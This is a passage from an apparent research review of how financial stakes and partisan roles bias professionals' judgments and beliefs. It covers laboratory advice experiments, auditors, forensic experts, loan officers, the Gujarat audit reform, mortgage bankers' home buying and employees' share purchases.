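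Many people choose this protection for themselves. Among participants who said they worked in finance, insurance or law, 55 percent asked to see the draw before the commission, as did 45 percent of a general online sample. About half of the professionals who made that choice said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 7 percent of those who asked to see the commission first.

Few advisers said they were indifferent to the order in which they saw the draw and the commission, and many were willing to pay for the order they preferred. Thirty percent chose to see the draw first when doing so cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, and 41 percent chose to see the commission first when that cost 5 cents. Advisers who preferred to see the draw first were more likely to avoid learning their commission in a later task (55 percent against 31 percent).

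Some people may seek out conditions that make bias easy. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who had asked to see the commission first were 19.5 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who had asked to see the draw first. In 25 percent of cases, the computer could override the adviser's choice, and these cases help explain the gap. Among advisers who wanted the commission first, those who saw the draw first instead gave the biased recommendation about 10 points less often, and among advisers who wanted the draw first, those who saw the commission first instead gave it 9 points more often.

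By these figures, roughly half of the gap came from the order in which people saw the information and half from differences between the people who chose each order. A compulsory rule would therefore improve the advice of many advisers whom a voluntary rule would miss. Advisers who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were only slightly more likely to ask for the commission first, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation of selfishness, so the choice is not a reliable guide to character.

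Outsiders seem to understand the effect as well. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia paid some third parties when advisers earned their commission and others when clients got the better product. The second group was more likely to make the adviser look at the draw first.

### Wishful thinking with nobody to advise

Advisers on commission want to earn money and to think of themselves as honest, and a convenient belief helps them do both. A financial stake alone only gives people a reason to hope for a particular outcome. Mayraz's experiment on wheat prices comes close to isolating that hope, because its Farmers and Bakers had nobody to persuade and no conduct to excuse. Farmers, who hoped for high prices, predicted higher prices than Bakers did from the same kinds of price charts. The difference was no smaller when Mayraz paid more for accuracy, and it was larger when participants were less certain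 of their predictions.

Engelmann and colleagues also tested their model of anxious waiting. Participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They made more mistakes on the patterns linked to a shock or loss, and the bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to identify. When a pattern could only bring a monetary gain, wishful thinking disappeared. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions are an important cause of wishful thinking. On that view, a person afraid of losing savings is at greater risk of self-deception than one hoping for a bonus of the same size.

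Two studies found little or no wishful thinking in how people respond to news about money. Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, tested whether people give more weight to good news than to bad when only money is at stake. On average they did not, and their beliefs stayed close to what the laws of probability require. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared news about people's own performance, news about money and news that did not matter to them. People weighted good and bad news differently, but the difference was similar in all three settings. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for this difference, since people have no reason to distort news that does not matter to them.

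The difference between gains and losses could reconcile Barron's result with the one on electric shocks, but it does not explain why Mayraz found a bias among people who could only gain. A better explanation may be the kind of evidence participants received. Barron and Coutts gave people signals of known reliability, so there was a correct way to use each one, whereas nobody can say exactly what one of Mayraz's wheat charts implies about next month's price. The small shifts in belief in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's game fit this explanation, since the odds there were also known. But no single experiment has varied all of these features together, so the explanation rests on comparing studies with different participants and methods.

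### Larger stakes and payment for accuracy

In the simple model, the bias is s/c, where s is the strength of the wish and c is the difficulty of distorting the belief. Ambiguity lowers c, so the model predicts a larger bias when there is more ambiguity. Mayraz found this, as did Engelmann and colleagues. Evidence on the model's other predictions is weaker.

If the stake s doubles, the bias should double too. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia repeated their experiment with stakes 10 and 100 times as high, raising the 15-cent commission to $1.50 and $15. The effect of information order on recommendations did not change significantly, but only 110 people took part at the highest stakes, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change. The clients' payoffs also seem to have risen with the commission, in which case biased advice did more harm as it became more profitable. If s and c both rose tenfold,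 s/c, and with it the predicted bias, would stay the same.

In another test, they kept the clients' payoffs fixed, varied only the commission, and charged advisers 5 cents to see the commission first. The share who paid was 13 percent for a 1-cent commission, 41 percent for 15 cents and 44 percent for 30 cents. The low first figure is unsurprising, since paying 5 cents to help earn 1 cent loses money. The small rise from 15 to 30 cents is more informative. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that people feel no moral struggle over a large enough commission and take it without needing an excuse. If so, higher stakes could produce more biased advice but less self-deception. They also note that earlier work by Coutts and by Engelmann and colleagues sometimes found that belief distortion did not change with the stakes.

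These experiments can't show how a stake that is a large part of someone's wealth affects their judgment, because the sums were small even after a hundredfold increase and participants had at most a few minutes to grow attached to them.

Paying people for accuracy has had equally mixed results. It did not reduce the bias in Mayraz's experiment, and Engelmann and colleagues found that it helped only when extra effort could make the evidence clearer. That supports Mayraz's view that these payments work only indirectly. When further study cannot settle the question, people who sincerely hold a biased belief have no reason to change their answer for a bonus, because they already think it is right.

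### Replications of self-serving belief experiments

*Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people think badly of others to excuse their own greed. An "allocator" and a partner each start with 10 tokens. The partner can accept a side payment that makes everyone's tokens worth less. The allocator, who does not know whether the partner accepted, can then move tokens between the two accounts. Some allocators can move up to two tokens and others up to eight.

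Partners do not know which limit applies, so the limit is not evidence about their honesty. Yet allocators who could take eight tokens were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the side payment. They also estimated that more of the partners in the room had accepted it.

Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the experiment in Pittsburgh with 77 allocators instead of 65. The effect on beliefs about the partner fell to 22.5 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on beliefs about everyone in the room almost disappeared. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that people distort only the beliefs they need to, and allocators need to think badly only of their own partner. The pay for accuracy may also have mattered, since it was $1 for a correct guess about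 the partner and $5 for an accurate estimate about the whole room. Ahumada and colleagues also changed the instructions to state explicitly that partners did not know the limit.

Other replication attempts got conflicting results. Ahumada and colleagues report that a replication by Ging-Jehli and two co-authors used the original instructions and got results similar to the original for both beliefs. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, used a larger sample and a somewhat different design and did not find the effect. If anything, beliefs leaned the other way. Verrina concludes from the three attempts together that self-serving beliefs about other people in such games are sensitive to the setting and hard to capture. A result that depends this much on details of the design is weak support for a general claim about money and belief.

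Ahumada and colleagues also repeated two experiments on excuses that do not require a false belief. In one, by Exley, people became warier of a risky donation when the alternative was money for themselves. In the other, by Dana and two co-authors, people chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for someone else, and $5 for each. A second version hid the other person's payoff, though participants could reveal it for free with one click. The replication gave the other person's share to a children's hospital. The sizes of the original and repeated effects, in percentage points, were:

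| Experiment | Effect measured | Original | Ahumada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues | Belief that the partner took the side payment | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| Di Tella and colleagues | Estimated share of all partners who took it | 15.1 | 3.0 |
| Exley | Fall in the value placed on a risky donation | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Dana and co-authors | Rise in selfish choices when the harm is hidden | 36 | 38 |

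Only the effect of hiding the harm replicated at full size. In the replication, 17 percent of people made the selfish choice when they could see its consequences, and 55 percent did when they had to click to see them. Avoiding evidence may therefore lead to self-serving behaviour more reliably than misreading it does. This avoidance would be hard to detect with an accuracy incentive, because people who never looked can honestly report that they do not know. People who avoided information were no more likely than others to use risk or a low opinion of their partner to justify keeping more for themselves.

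## Experiments with auditors, forensic experts and loan officers

Laboratory experiments on commissions mostly use small sums and invented products, so even the practising advisers who take part are judging something outside their usual work. Auditors reading accounts and psychologists scoring offenders' files are doing familiar work. Training, written standards and concern for their reputation might keep them impartial, but experience might also make them better at finding a defensible reason for the answer a client wants.

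### Auditors judging doubtful accounts

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five short accounting cases to 139 auditors with an average of five years' experience. All worked for one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms in the United States. None of the cases had a clear answer under the accounting rules. In one, a company pays $200 million for a losing American football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million. The company records the whole $212 million difference as goodwill, an asset it does not have to write down every year, although the team will probably never earn anything.

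Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that an outside investor had hired them to examine the company. The clients were hypothetical, and no money depended on the answers. Auditors working for the company accepted its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The difference was statistically significant. Each auditor judged five cases, so it amounts to about two extra approvals for every five auditors.

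The auditors also said what they thought the correct figures were. Those working for the company gave figures somewhat more favourable to it, but Moore and colleagues report that the difference was not significant (p = .081, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time). The test statistic printed beside that value implies a p-value of about .046, which would be significant, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. If the groups were about equal in size, the published averages and spreads imply a p-value of roughly .07, which supports the report that the difference was not significant. But the gap was about a third of a standard deviation, almost as large as the gap in approvals, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a client affects what auditors approve but not what they calculate.

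Since nobody had a financial stake, any bias is an effect of the assigned role. It is less clear that the auditors' beliefs changed. An external auditor decides whether accounts comply with the rules, while an investor's adviser also judges whether the company is a good investment, and so might reasonably reject accounting that is lawful but flattering. Some auditors may also have answered as they imagined someone in that role would.

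Other features of the experiment probably made the effect smaller. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the participants had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Several worried that their old employer's fate would reflect badly on them. The participants rejected the accounting nearly three quarters of the time, whereas auditors in practice approve the vast majority of the accounts they examine.

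### Agents under three pay schemes

Real auditors have both a financial tie and a working relationship with their clients. To study these separately, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and students and put them in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a small company, each with their own agent. All four read the same background report. The buyer and seller each stated what the company was worth, the agents endorsed those figures or suggested changes, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

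Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter saw. The instructions were to be as impartial as possible, and agents earned $3 if they came within $3 million of the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. The average valuation was $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

The agents worked under one of three pay schemes. Some received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus a share of their client's success, worth 50 cents for every $1 million on the price. The rest received $3 plus whatever their client chose to award them afterwards, up to $10, like advisers hoping for repeat business. The gap between the two sides' private valuations did not differ significantly between the schemes. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing when their client got a good price, and could earn more only by being accurate, yet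 their role still biased them strongly towards their client.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence on whether money widens the gap between the sides. Its 56 agents were spread over six combinations of side and pay, about nine in each. Agents on the same side typically differed by about $6.4 million, so a comparison of the gap under two pay schemes has a standard error of about $4.2 million. Pay would have had to change the gap by about $8 million, as much as the entire difference between the sides, to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

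Money may have affected what agents told their clients. Only 17 percent of those hoping for future business endorsed their client's figure unchanged, compared with about half of the other agents. When agents suggested a change, they usually recommended a more extreme figure, such as a higher price for a seller. Moore and colleagues conclude that financial incentives influenced public reports more than private beliefs. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. They report two tests of the difference in endorsements as significant, but the published statistic for one implies a p-value of about .09.

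The accuracy incentive and the secrecy of the private valuations suggest that agents believed what they wrote. But Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may instead have wanted to be consistent with their earlier public statements. A $3 bonus might not outweigh the discomfort of contradicting oneself. Agents had also just read their client's figure, and a number seen first tends to pull later estimates towards it. Their private valuations did follow the client's figure quite closely (a correlation of 0.63), but the side they worked for still made a difference after Moore and colleagues controlled for this.

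### Closeness to the client

The third experiment used the same company and another 112 people. Every agent received a fixed $9. Some agents never met their clients, others sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and a third group first spent a few minutes talking with them about topics such as their home towns and hobbies. Moore and colleagues expected closer contact to produce more bias.

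Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million, so the role effect appeared again in a new sample, though with the same researchers and materials. Closeness to the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their client leaned $1.4 million towards the client's side on average, compared with $3.5 million for all the others, but this difference could easily be chance (p = .11). The groups were as small as before, and a short conversation creates much less closeness than years of working with a client.

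The buyers and sellers also gave private valuations this time, and they too earned money for accuracy. Buyers averaged $11.0 million and sellers $18.4 million, a gap of $7.4 million, compared with $5.2 million between the agents. Their financial stake in the price, which the agents lacked, might explain the wider gap, but they also did the bargaining, which may have made them more partisan regardless of money.

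### Bias people admit and bias they show

After giving their valuations, agents estimated how far their role had shifted them. The table compares these estimates with the distance between the agents' average valuation and the professors' $14 million:

| | Shift agents admitted | Distance from $14 million |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, sellers' agents | $0.89 million too high | $3.6 million too high |
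| Second experiment, buyers' agents | $0.13 million too low | $4.2 million too low |
| Third experiment, sellers' agents | $1.14 million too high | $2.5 million too high |
| Third experiment, buyers' agents | $0.61 million too low | $2.7 million too low |

This report gives the error of sellers' agents in the second experiment as $3.6 million. The paper's text gives $2.9 million, but that does not fit their average valuation of $17.6 million, which appears in both the text and the results table.

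The comparison assumes that the professors were right. Comparing the two sides with each other avoids this. In the second experiment, the sides were $7.8 million apart and admitted to shifts totaling about $1 million. In the third, they were $5.2 million apart and admitted to shifts totaling $1.75 million. Participants could report a shift of at most $3 million in either direction, which may have lowered the averages a little, but most people must have answered well below that limit.

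People were more willing to admit bias in general terms. In the second experiment, agents were asked to rate the bias in their private valuations from 0 to 10, and their average answer was 4.6. They had been paid to remove that bias but had not done so. Perhaps they did not know how, or had not thought about it until they were asked.

Agents could also bet on their valuations, winning more if they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. In the third experiment, 57 percent took the bet, but only 25 percent of all agents were that close. This supports the view that the agents were sincere.

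### Moral seduction theory

Four years before these experiments appeared, three of the same researchers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed an explanation for accounting scandals such as Enron's. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most professionals who give in to a conflict of interest do not realise they are doing so. Pressure to slant their conclusions builds up gradually, in a process the researchers call moral seduction.

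They describe an auditor who allows a client an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor endorses a clear violation to avoid admitting the previous mistakes, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, the two are covering up what they have done. The auditor would find it much harder to rationalize a sudden jump to fraud.

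The 2010 experiments support parts of this theory. Agents were aware of their own bias but underestimated it. The auditors in the first experiment favoured a client they had only read about, so some bias can arise without a gradual slide. But the slide is the most distinctive part of the theory, and single-session experiments cannot test it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite several studies in which audit quality declined as the relationship between auditor and client grew longer. The same pattern could arise if companies keep lenient auditors and replace strict ones.

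The evidence for two other predictions was weaker. The theory implies that people accept someone else's questionable figure more readily than they would propose one themselves. If so, requiring auditors to work out their own figure first might make them stricter. Half the auditors in the first experiment did this, and it made no difference to their approvals.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues also expected professionals to depart further from their duties as the financial incentive grew. Moore and colleagues found no such effect on private valuations. They suggest that people paid to take a side can tell themselves they said partisan things for the money, while people without that excuse may resolve the inconsistency by coming to believe what they said. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest something similar about large commissions. However, the groups in the second experiment were too small to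 show whether the size of the incentive really had no effect.

### Forensic experts scoring the same offenders

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists to judge how dangerous an offender is. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes studies of real cases in which opposing experts assessed the same sex offenders with the same instruments and tended to give scores that helped their own side. Lawyers might choose experts who already agree with them (selection), or experts might move towards a side once it hires them, which Murrie and Boccaccini call adversarial allegiance.

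To find out, Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts received free training in two risk-assessment tools and agreed to return a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer then briefed them for 15 minutes, posing as a prosecutor to some and as a defence lawyer to others. The briefings were mildly partisan; the defence lawyer might remark, for example, that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. All the experts received the same files, taken from real cases, and only four guessed that the job was not genuine.

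One of the tools was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a score of 30 or more usually marks an offender as dangerous. In each of the three main cases, experts working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than experts working for the defence. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of these pairings, whereas ordinary variation in scoring should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent. The effect was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. This fits the prediction that ambiguity leaves more room for bias.

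Random assignment rules out selection as the cause of these gaps, but it is less certain that money caused them. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, a university announcement of the study, attributes the effect to experts' paychecks, though both sides paid the same and the experiment varied only which side hired the expert. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the lawyers also hinted at future paid work, which gave the experts some financial reason to please whoever had hired them. A comparison group with no prospect of further work would have shown whether that mattered.

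The experiment also did not test whether the scores were sincere. The experts believed they were working for a real client, and nobody paid them for accuracy, so some may have shaded their scores on purpose. Their later comments suggest that most did not think of themselves as biased. When the researchers sent them their results, they accepted that allegiance exists but attributed it to other people. Public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced ones. But someone who had knowingly shaded scores might say the same things.

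*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations* reports a similar pattern in surveys of forensic evaluators, who saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. They named willpower and introspection as possible remedies, but neither is likely to help people who cannot see their own bias.

Other experiments that tried to produce allegiance have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes one study in which letters from the defence or the prosecution swayed people acting as expert witnesses, and a later one in which similar letters did not. In the paper's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed a child's allegation of sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the accessory prosecution or the court. The side they worked for had no significant effect on how credible they found the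 allegation, but those working for the defence gave more weight to points that undermined the child's statement.

Some participants also had to compare rival explanations of the allegation by checking each piece of evidence against each explanation in a grid. This made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they emphasised. Otzipka and Volbert recruited fewer than the 206 participants they had planned for, so they may have missed a modest effect. More than half of the participants were still students. Even so, the result on emphasis matters for courts, because an expert with a balanced opinion can still write a one-sided report.

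### Loan officers and pay that rewards approval

None of the experiments above varied what the participants earned. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) varied the pay of 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had about ten years' experience. The officers reviewed real applications for small business loans. A bank had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers weren't told.

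In each session, officers learned how they would be paid and then judged six loan applications. The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. A volume scheme paid for every approval, whether or not the loan was repaid. A stricter scheme paid for good loans and penalised bad ones. Average earnings were about one and a half times the typical participant's hourly wage, which is a meaningful sum but far smaller than a career's worth of bonuses.

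Officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. Their pay did not depend on these ratings, and the researchers told them that the staff running the sessions never reviewed them. Cole and colleagues found that officers approved about 8 percentage points more loans under the volume scheme than under the baseline scheme, and also rated the same loans as safer. The ratings rose by as much as 0.16 standard deviations according to the paper's results section, or 0.3 according to its introduction. A bank that relied on its officers' ratings could therefore end up with worse loans and still judge them to be safer.

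This is better evidence of an effect of money than anything in Moore and colleagues' experiments. Every officer had the same role and nobody argued for a borrower, so the difference in ratings came from the pay scheme. The finding is also consistent with Moore and colleagues' null result. In their second experiment, agents on opposite sides differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, and with 56 agents the experiment had almost no chance of detecting a further effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Money may affect professional judgment, but much less than working for a side does. The comparison is rough because Cole and colleagues changed how one group was paid, while Moore and colleagues put people in direct opposition.

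It is unclear whether the officers believed their ratings, because Cole and colleagues give three explanations that they cannot separate. Officers paid for volume might have read the files less carefully and missed warning signs. They might have raised their ratings to avoid looking bad for approving loans they had rated poorly. Or they might have disliked approving bad loans and persuaded themselves that the loans were good. Only the last is motivated reasoning in the full sense. The first also produces a sincere belief, but it comes from not looking, as when people in laboratory games avoid information. Officers paid for volume did not open significantly fewer sections of each file, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful drop in effort.

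The officers were not rewarded for accurate ratings, and they could have feared looking inconsistent even with a promise that nobody would check. Employees also learn from a volume bonus what the bank wants, so part of the effect could come from following an implied instruction. Having some officers rate the loans before learning their pay scheme would help show whether the scheme changed what they believed.

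Under the stricter scheme, by contrast, officers read more of each file and were 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that later went bad. This fits Engelmann and colleagues' finding that paying for accuracy helps when extra effort can make the evidence clearer. Officers' responses to pay did not depend on traits such as optimism or overconfidence, so a bank could not avoid the problem just by hiring more cautious people.

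### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

If working for a client biases judgment, paying auditors a fixed fee will not be enough to remove the bias, since Moore and colleagues' fixed-fee agents were biased too. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues proposed that a company hire an audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, without being able to dismiss it, and then switch to a different firm. Auditors would sell the company no other services, could not take jobs there, and would make their own assessments instead of approving the company's. The board's audit committee, rather than the managers whose work was under review, would choose the auditor. They also described a proposal by the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen in which companies would buy insurance against misleading accounts, and the insurers would choose the auditors.

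Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years.

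Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the work. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the pollution readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers', with pay ranging from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

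At the factories that still hired their own auditors, 29 percent of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many reported figures fell just below it. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Factories under the reform also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. The factories presumably expected the regulator to learn the truth and penalise them.

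Differences between the auditors do not seem to explain the improvement. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firms reported more honestly when someone other than the factory had chosen and paid them and might check their work.

The trial cannot show which part of the reform did this, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but that evidence does not come from random assignment. The parts may also depend on each other, since without checks a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. The trial therefore supports the whole package, but does not show that having a neutral body choose the auditor would be enough by itself, for factories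 or for the outside evaluators of AI companies.

The trial also does not show whether auditors had been lying or had believed their reports. Duflo and colleagues compared public reports with repeat measurements, but did not ask auditors in private what they thought the factories emitted. Random assignment and central payment would reduce both lying and sincere bias, since they remove the reward for a lenient report and much of the reason to want one. Checks and bonuses would deter lying and might also lead a sincere but careless auditor to measure properly.

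The prices suggest that much of the false reporting was deliberate. Factories that hired their own auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors must have skipped some of the measurements and made up the numbers. Auditors who make up a reading know they have done so, even if they sincerely believe that the factory is probably within the limit.

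## Records of bankers and of employees who own company shares

Duflo and colleagues had to infer what the auditors in Gujarat knew, because nobody asked the auditors privately. Bankers and employees often leave better evidence of what they believe, because many of them invest their own savings in what they vouch for at work. Researchers can study these investments without interviewing anyone, and the sums are far larger than the bonuses paid in experiments.

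### Bankers who bought homes during the housing boom

Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. Many people later concluded that the bankers had expected the crash and kept selling because the business paid so well. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking up the bankers' own homes in public records.

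The researchers took the names of 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in 2006. They compared these managers with 400 financial analysts who followed large companies other than home builders, and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but they had less reason to know about trouble in the mortgage market.

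The homes the managers bought between 2000 and 2010 cost about $762,000 on average. A 30 percent fall in price would lose the owner of such a home about $229,000, or two thirds of the average yearly income that managers reported when they took out mortgages during the boom. A manager who foresaw the crash therefore had a strong reason to sell, or at least to stop buying.

On average they did neither. In 2005, managers gave up 2.4 homes for every 100 homeowners among them without buying a replacement, compared with 4.4 for analysts and 6.0 for lawyers. They also bought more. The table shows how often homeowners in each group bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one:

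| Purchases per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, only the gap between managers and analysts in 2005 was statistically significant. The records are therefore good evidence that the managers were no more cautious than outsiders, but weaker evidence that they were more optimistic. The gap between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York, but that comparison includes only 52 people.

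Cheng and colleagues looked for signs that managers had bought homes despite expecting a crash. Managers typically borrowed about 80 percent of the price, as the other groups did, so they do not seem to have borrowed unusually heavily in order to leave lenders with the loss. They also showed little sign of favouring states where lenders find it hard to pursue borrowers' other assets. Judging by the income data, they did not buy simply because they had bonuses to spend, since they paid no less relative to their incomes than the other groups did. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether managers had bet against housing in the financial markets, though such bets were difficult and costly.

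The average manager, then, probably did not expect house prices to collapse, but it is much less clear that their jobs were the reason. People who were enthusiastic about housing may have chosen to work in mortgages. The managers did not clearly buy more property than the analysts in 2000 or 2001, which is evidence against a long-standing enthusiasm, but optimists might have started buying only once the boom was under way. Colleagues who worked on the same products and heard the same arguments might also have persuaded each other, regardless of their bonuses. Cheng and colleagues mention groupthink as a possible cause and say that their tests cannot distinguish between the possible reasons for the managers' unawareness.

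The managers may also have made an honest mistake that anyone with their information would have made. But in an early draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers, who also knew the property market well, did better with their own homes than the managers did. This counts against the honest-mistake explanation, although the difference could easily be luck because it comes from a single boom and crash.

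Comparing the managers with each other comes closer to testing the effect of the stake. Of the 400, 161 worked for firms that issued mortgage securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. Issuers earned money by selling the securities, while investors stood to lose if they overpaid. Cheng and colleagues compared each manager's gains from buying and selling homes with what they would have made by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. On this measure, managers at issuers did 6 percentage points worse than those at investors. This would be expected if the stake had affected their beliefs, but also if the people most optimistic about housing had gone into selling. Cole and colleagues found that loan officers rated loans as safer when they earned more for approving them. This is better evidence of cause because the researchers assigned the officers' pay at random.

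The managers' own homes are weaker evidence of what they thought of the loans they packaged, because the managers were not the kind of risky borrowers who took out those loans. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who put together mortgage securities called them garbage. A manager could have believed that their own house was a safe investment while knowing that some of the loans they sold were bad.

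### Retirement savings in company shares

Employees who buy shares in their own employer are betting more directly on the firm's conduct. Many people in the United States save for retirement through a 401(k) plan, where they choose among investments that may include their employer's shares. Choosing those shares is risky because an employee can lose both job and savings if the company fails, as happened at Enron and WorldCom. A large holding therefore looks like a sign of real confidence.

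Shlomo Benartzi (2001) found that employees put more of their retirement contributions into company shares when those shares had done well. Choi, Madrian and colleagues (2004), in *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock*, found the same tendency in the records of 94,191 plan members. Babenko and Sen (2010), in *Do non-executive employees have information?*, cite Benartzi's study as evidence that these contributions do not reflect knowledge of how the shares will perform.

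These employees seem to have sincerely expected past success to continue. Their stake need not have caused this mistake, because outsiders who own no shares can also expect a rising price to keep rising. Some employees may have had no opinion about the company at all. *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (2003), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study in which people put much less into company shares when their plan offered more alternatives, a pattern consistent with dividing their money equally among the options. Someone who does this puts a quarter of their savings into company shares if there are four options and a tenth if there are ten, without having thought about the company.

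Optimism about a company may also come before the stake in it. Economists have long wondered why companies give share options to ordinary staff, who have little influence on the share price and already depend on the company for their wages. Bergman and Jenter (2005), in *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, examine whether companies do this because their employees are too optimistic about the shares. An optimist will accept $100 worth of options in place of $120 in wages, which saves the company money. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory of stakes-dependent beliefs, people instead become optimistic because they hold the shares. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give shares to employees at random and measure their beliefs afterwards, and none of these studies did that.

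### Share purchases that predict how a company will do

Employees seem much better informed when they buy through an employee stock purchase plan, which lets staff buy their employer's shares at a discount, most often 15 percent. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, ranked companies by how much lower-level employees bought through these plans. Over the next year, shares in the top quarter of companies did 10 percent better than shares in the bottom quarter. Companies with heavy purchases were also less likely to break a run of rising earnings. The link between purchases and share returns was stronger at companies where insiders knew much more than outsiders, as one would expect if employees were using what they had learned at work.

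In their earlier slides, Babenko and Sen suggest that their findings differ from Benartzi's because purchase plans offer a large discount and people do not think of them as retirement savings. They add that Benartzi compared only 142 companies at a single point in time and did not adjust their returns for risk.

A single employee's purchase is very weak evidence of what that person believes. Employees who can resell discounted shares immediately can make a sure profit even if they expect the company to do badly. *Money Left on the Table* puts the average gain available at $3,079 a year, but only 30 percent of employees took it. Those who did were more familiar with shares, better educated and less short of cash. Purchases become informative only when researchers combine the decisions of thousands of people.

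Suppose that 32 percent of staff buy shares at a company that is about to do well, and 30 percent at one that is about to do badly. One person's decision is almost useless for telling the two companies apart. But if each company has 10,000 employees who decide independently, chance typically moves the percentage who buy by only

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046,

or about half a percentage point, so a gap of two points is easy to see. Adding up decisions would not remove a bias that everyone shares. If the staff of every company overvalued its shares by a fifth, the company with the best prospects would still tend to attract the most purchases. Employees can therefore be informative about which companies are better than others while being too optimistic about their own.

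Evidence from Norwegian managers shows more directly that people learn something about a company by working there. *Flying Below the Radar* (Hvide and Nielsen, 2026) studied executives just below the top, who do not have to disclose their share trades. When these executives bought shares in their own company, the shares beat comparable investments by 0.5 to 1 percentage points over the next month. Their purchases of other companies' shares did worse than expected, so they were not simply good investors.

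A working paper from the same project, Hvide and Nielsen (2021), also followed executives who changed jobs. They earned extra returns from trading a company's shares in the year after joining it, but little or none in the year before. Comparing the same people before and after rules out the explanation that companies hired people who already understood their shares. The executives could still have thought too highly of their employer overall while trading well on specific news, such as a coming contract.

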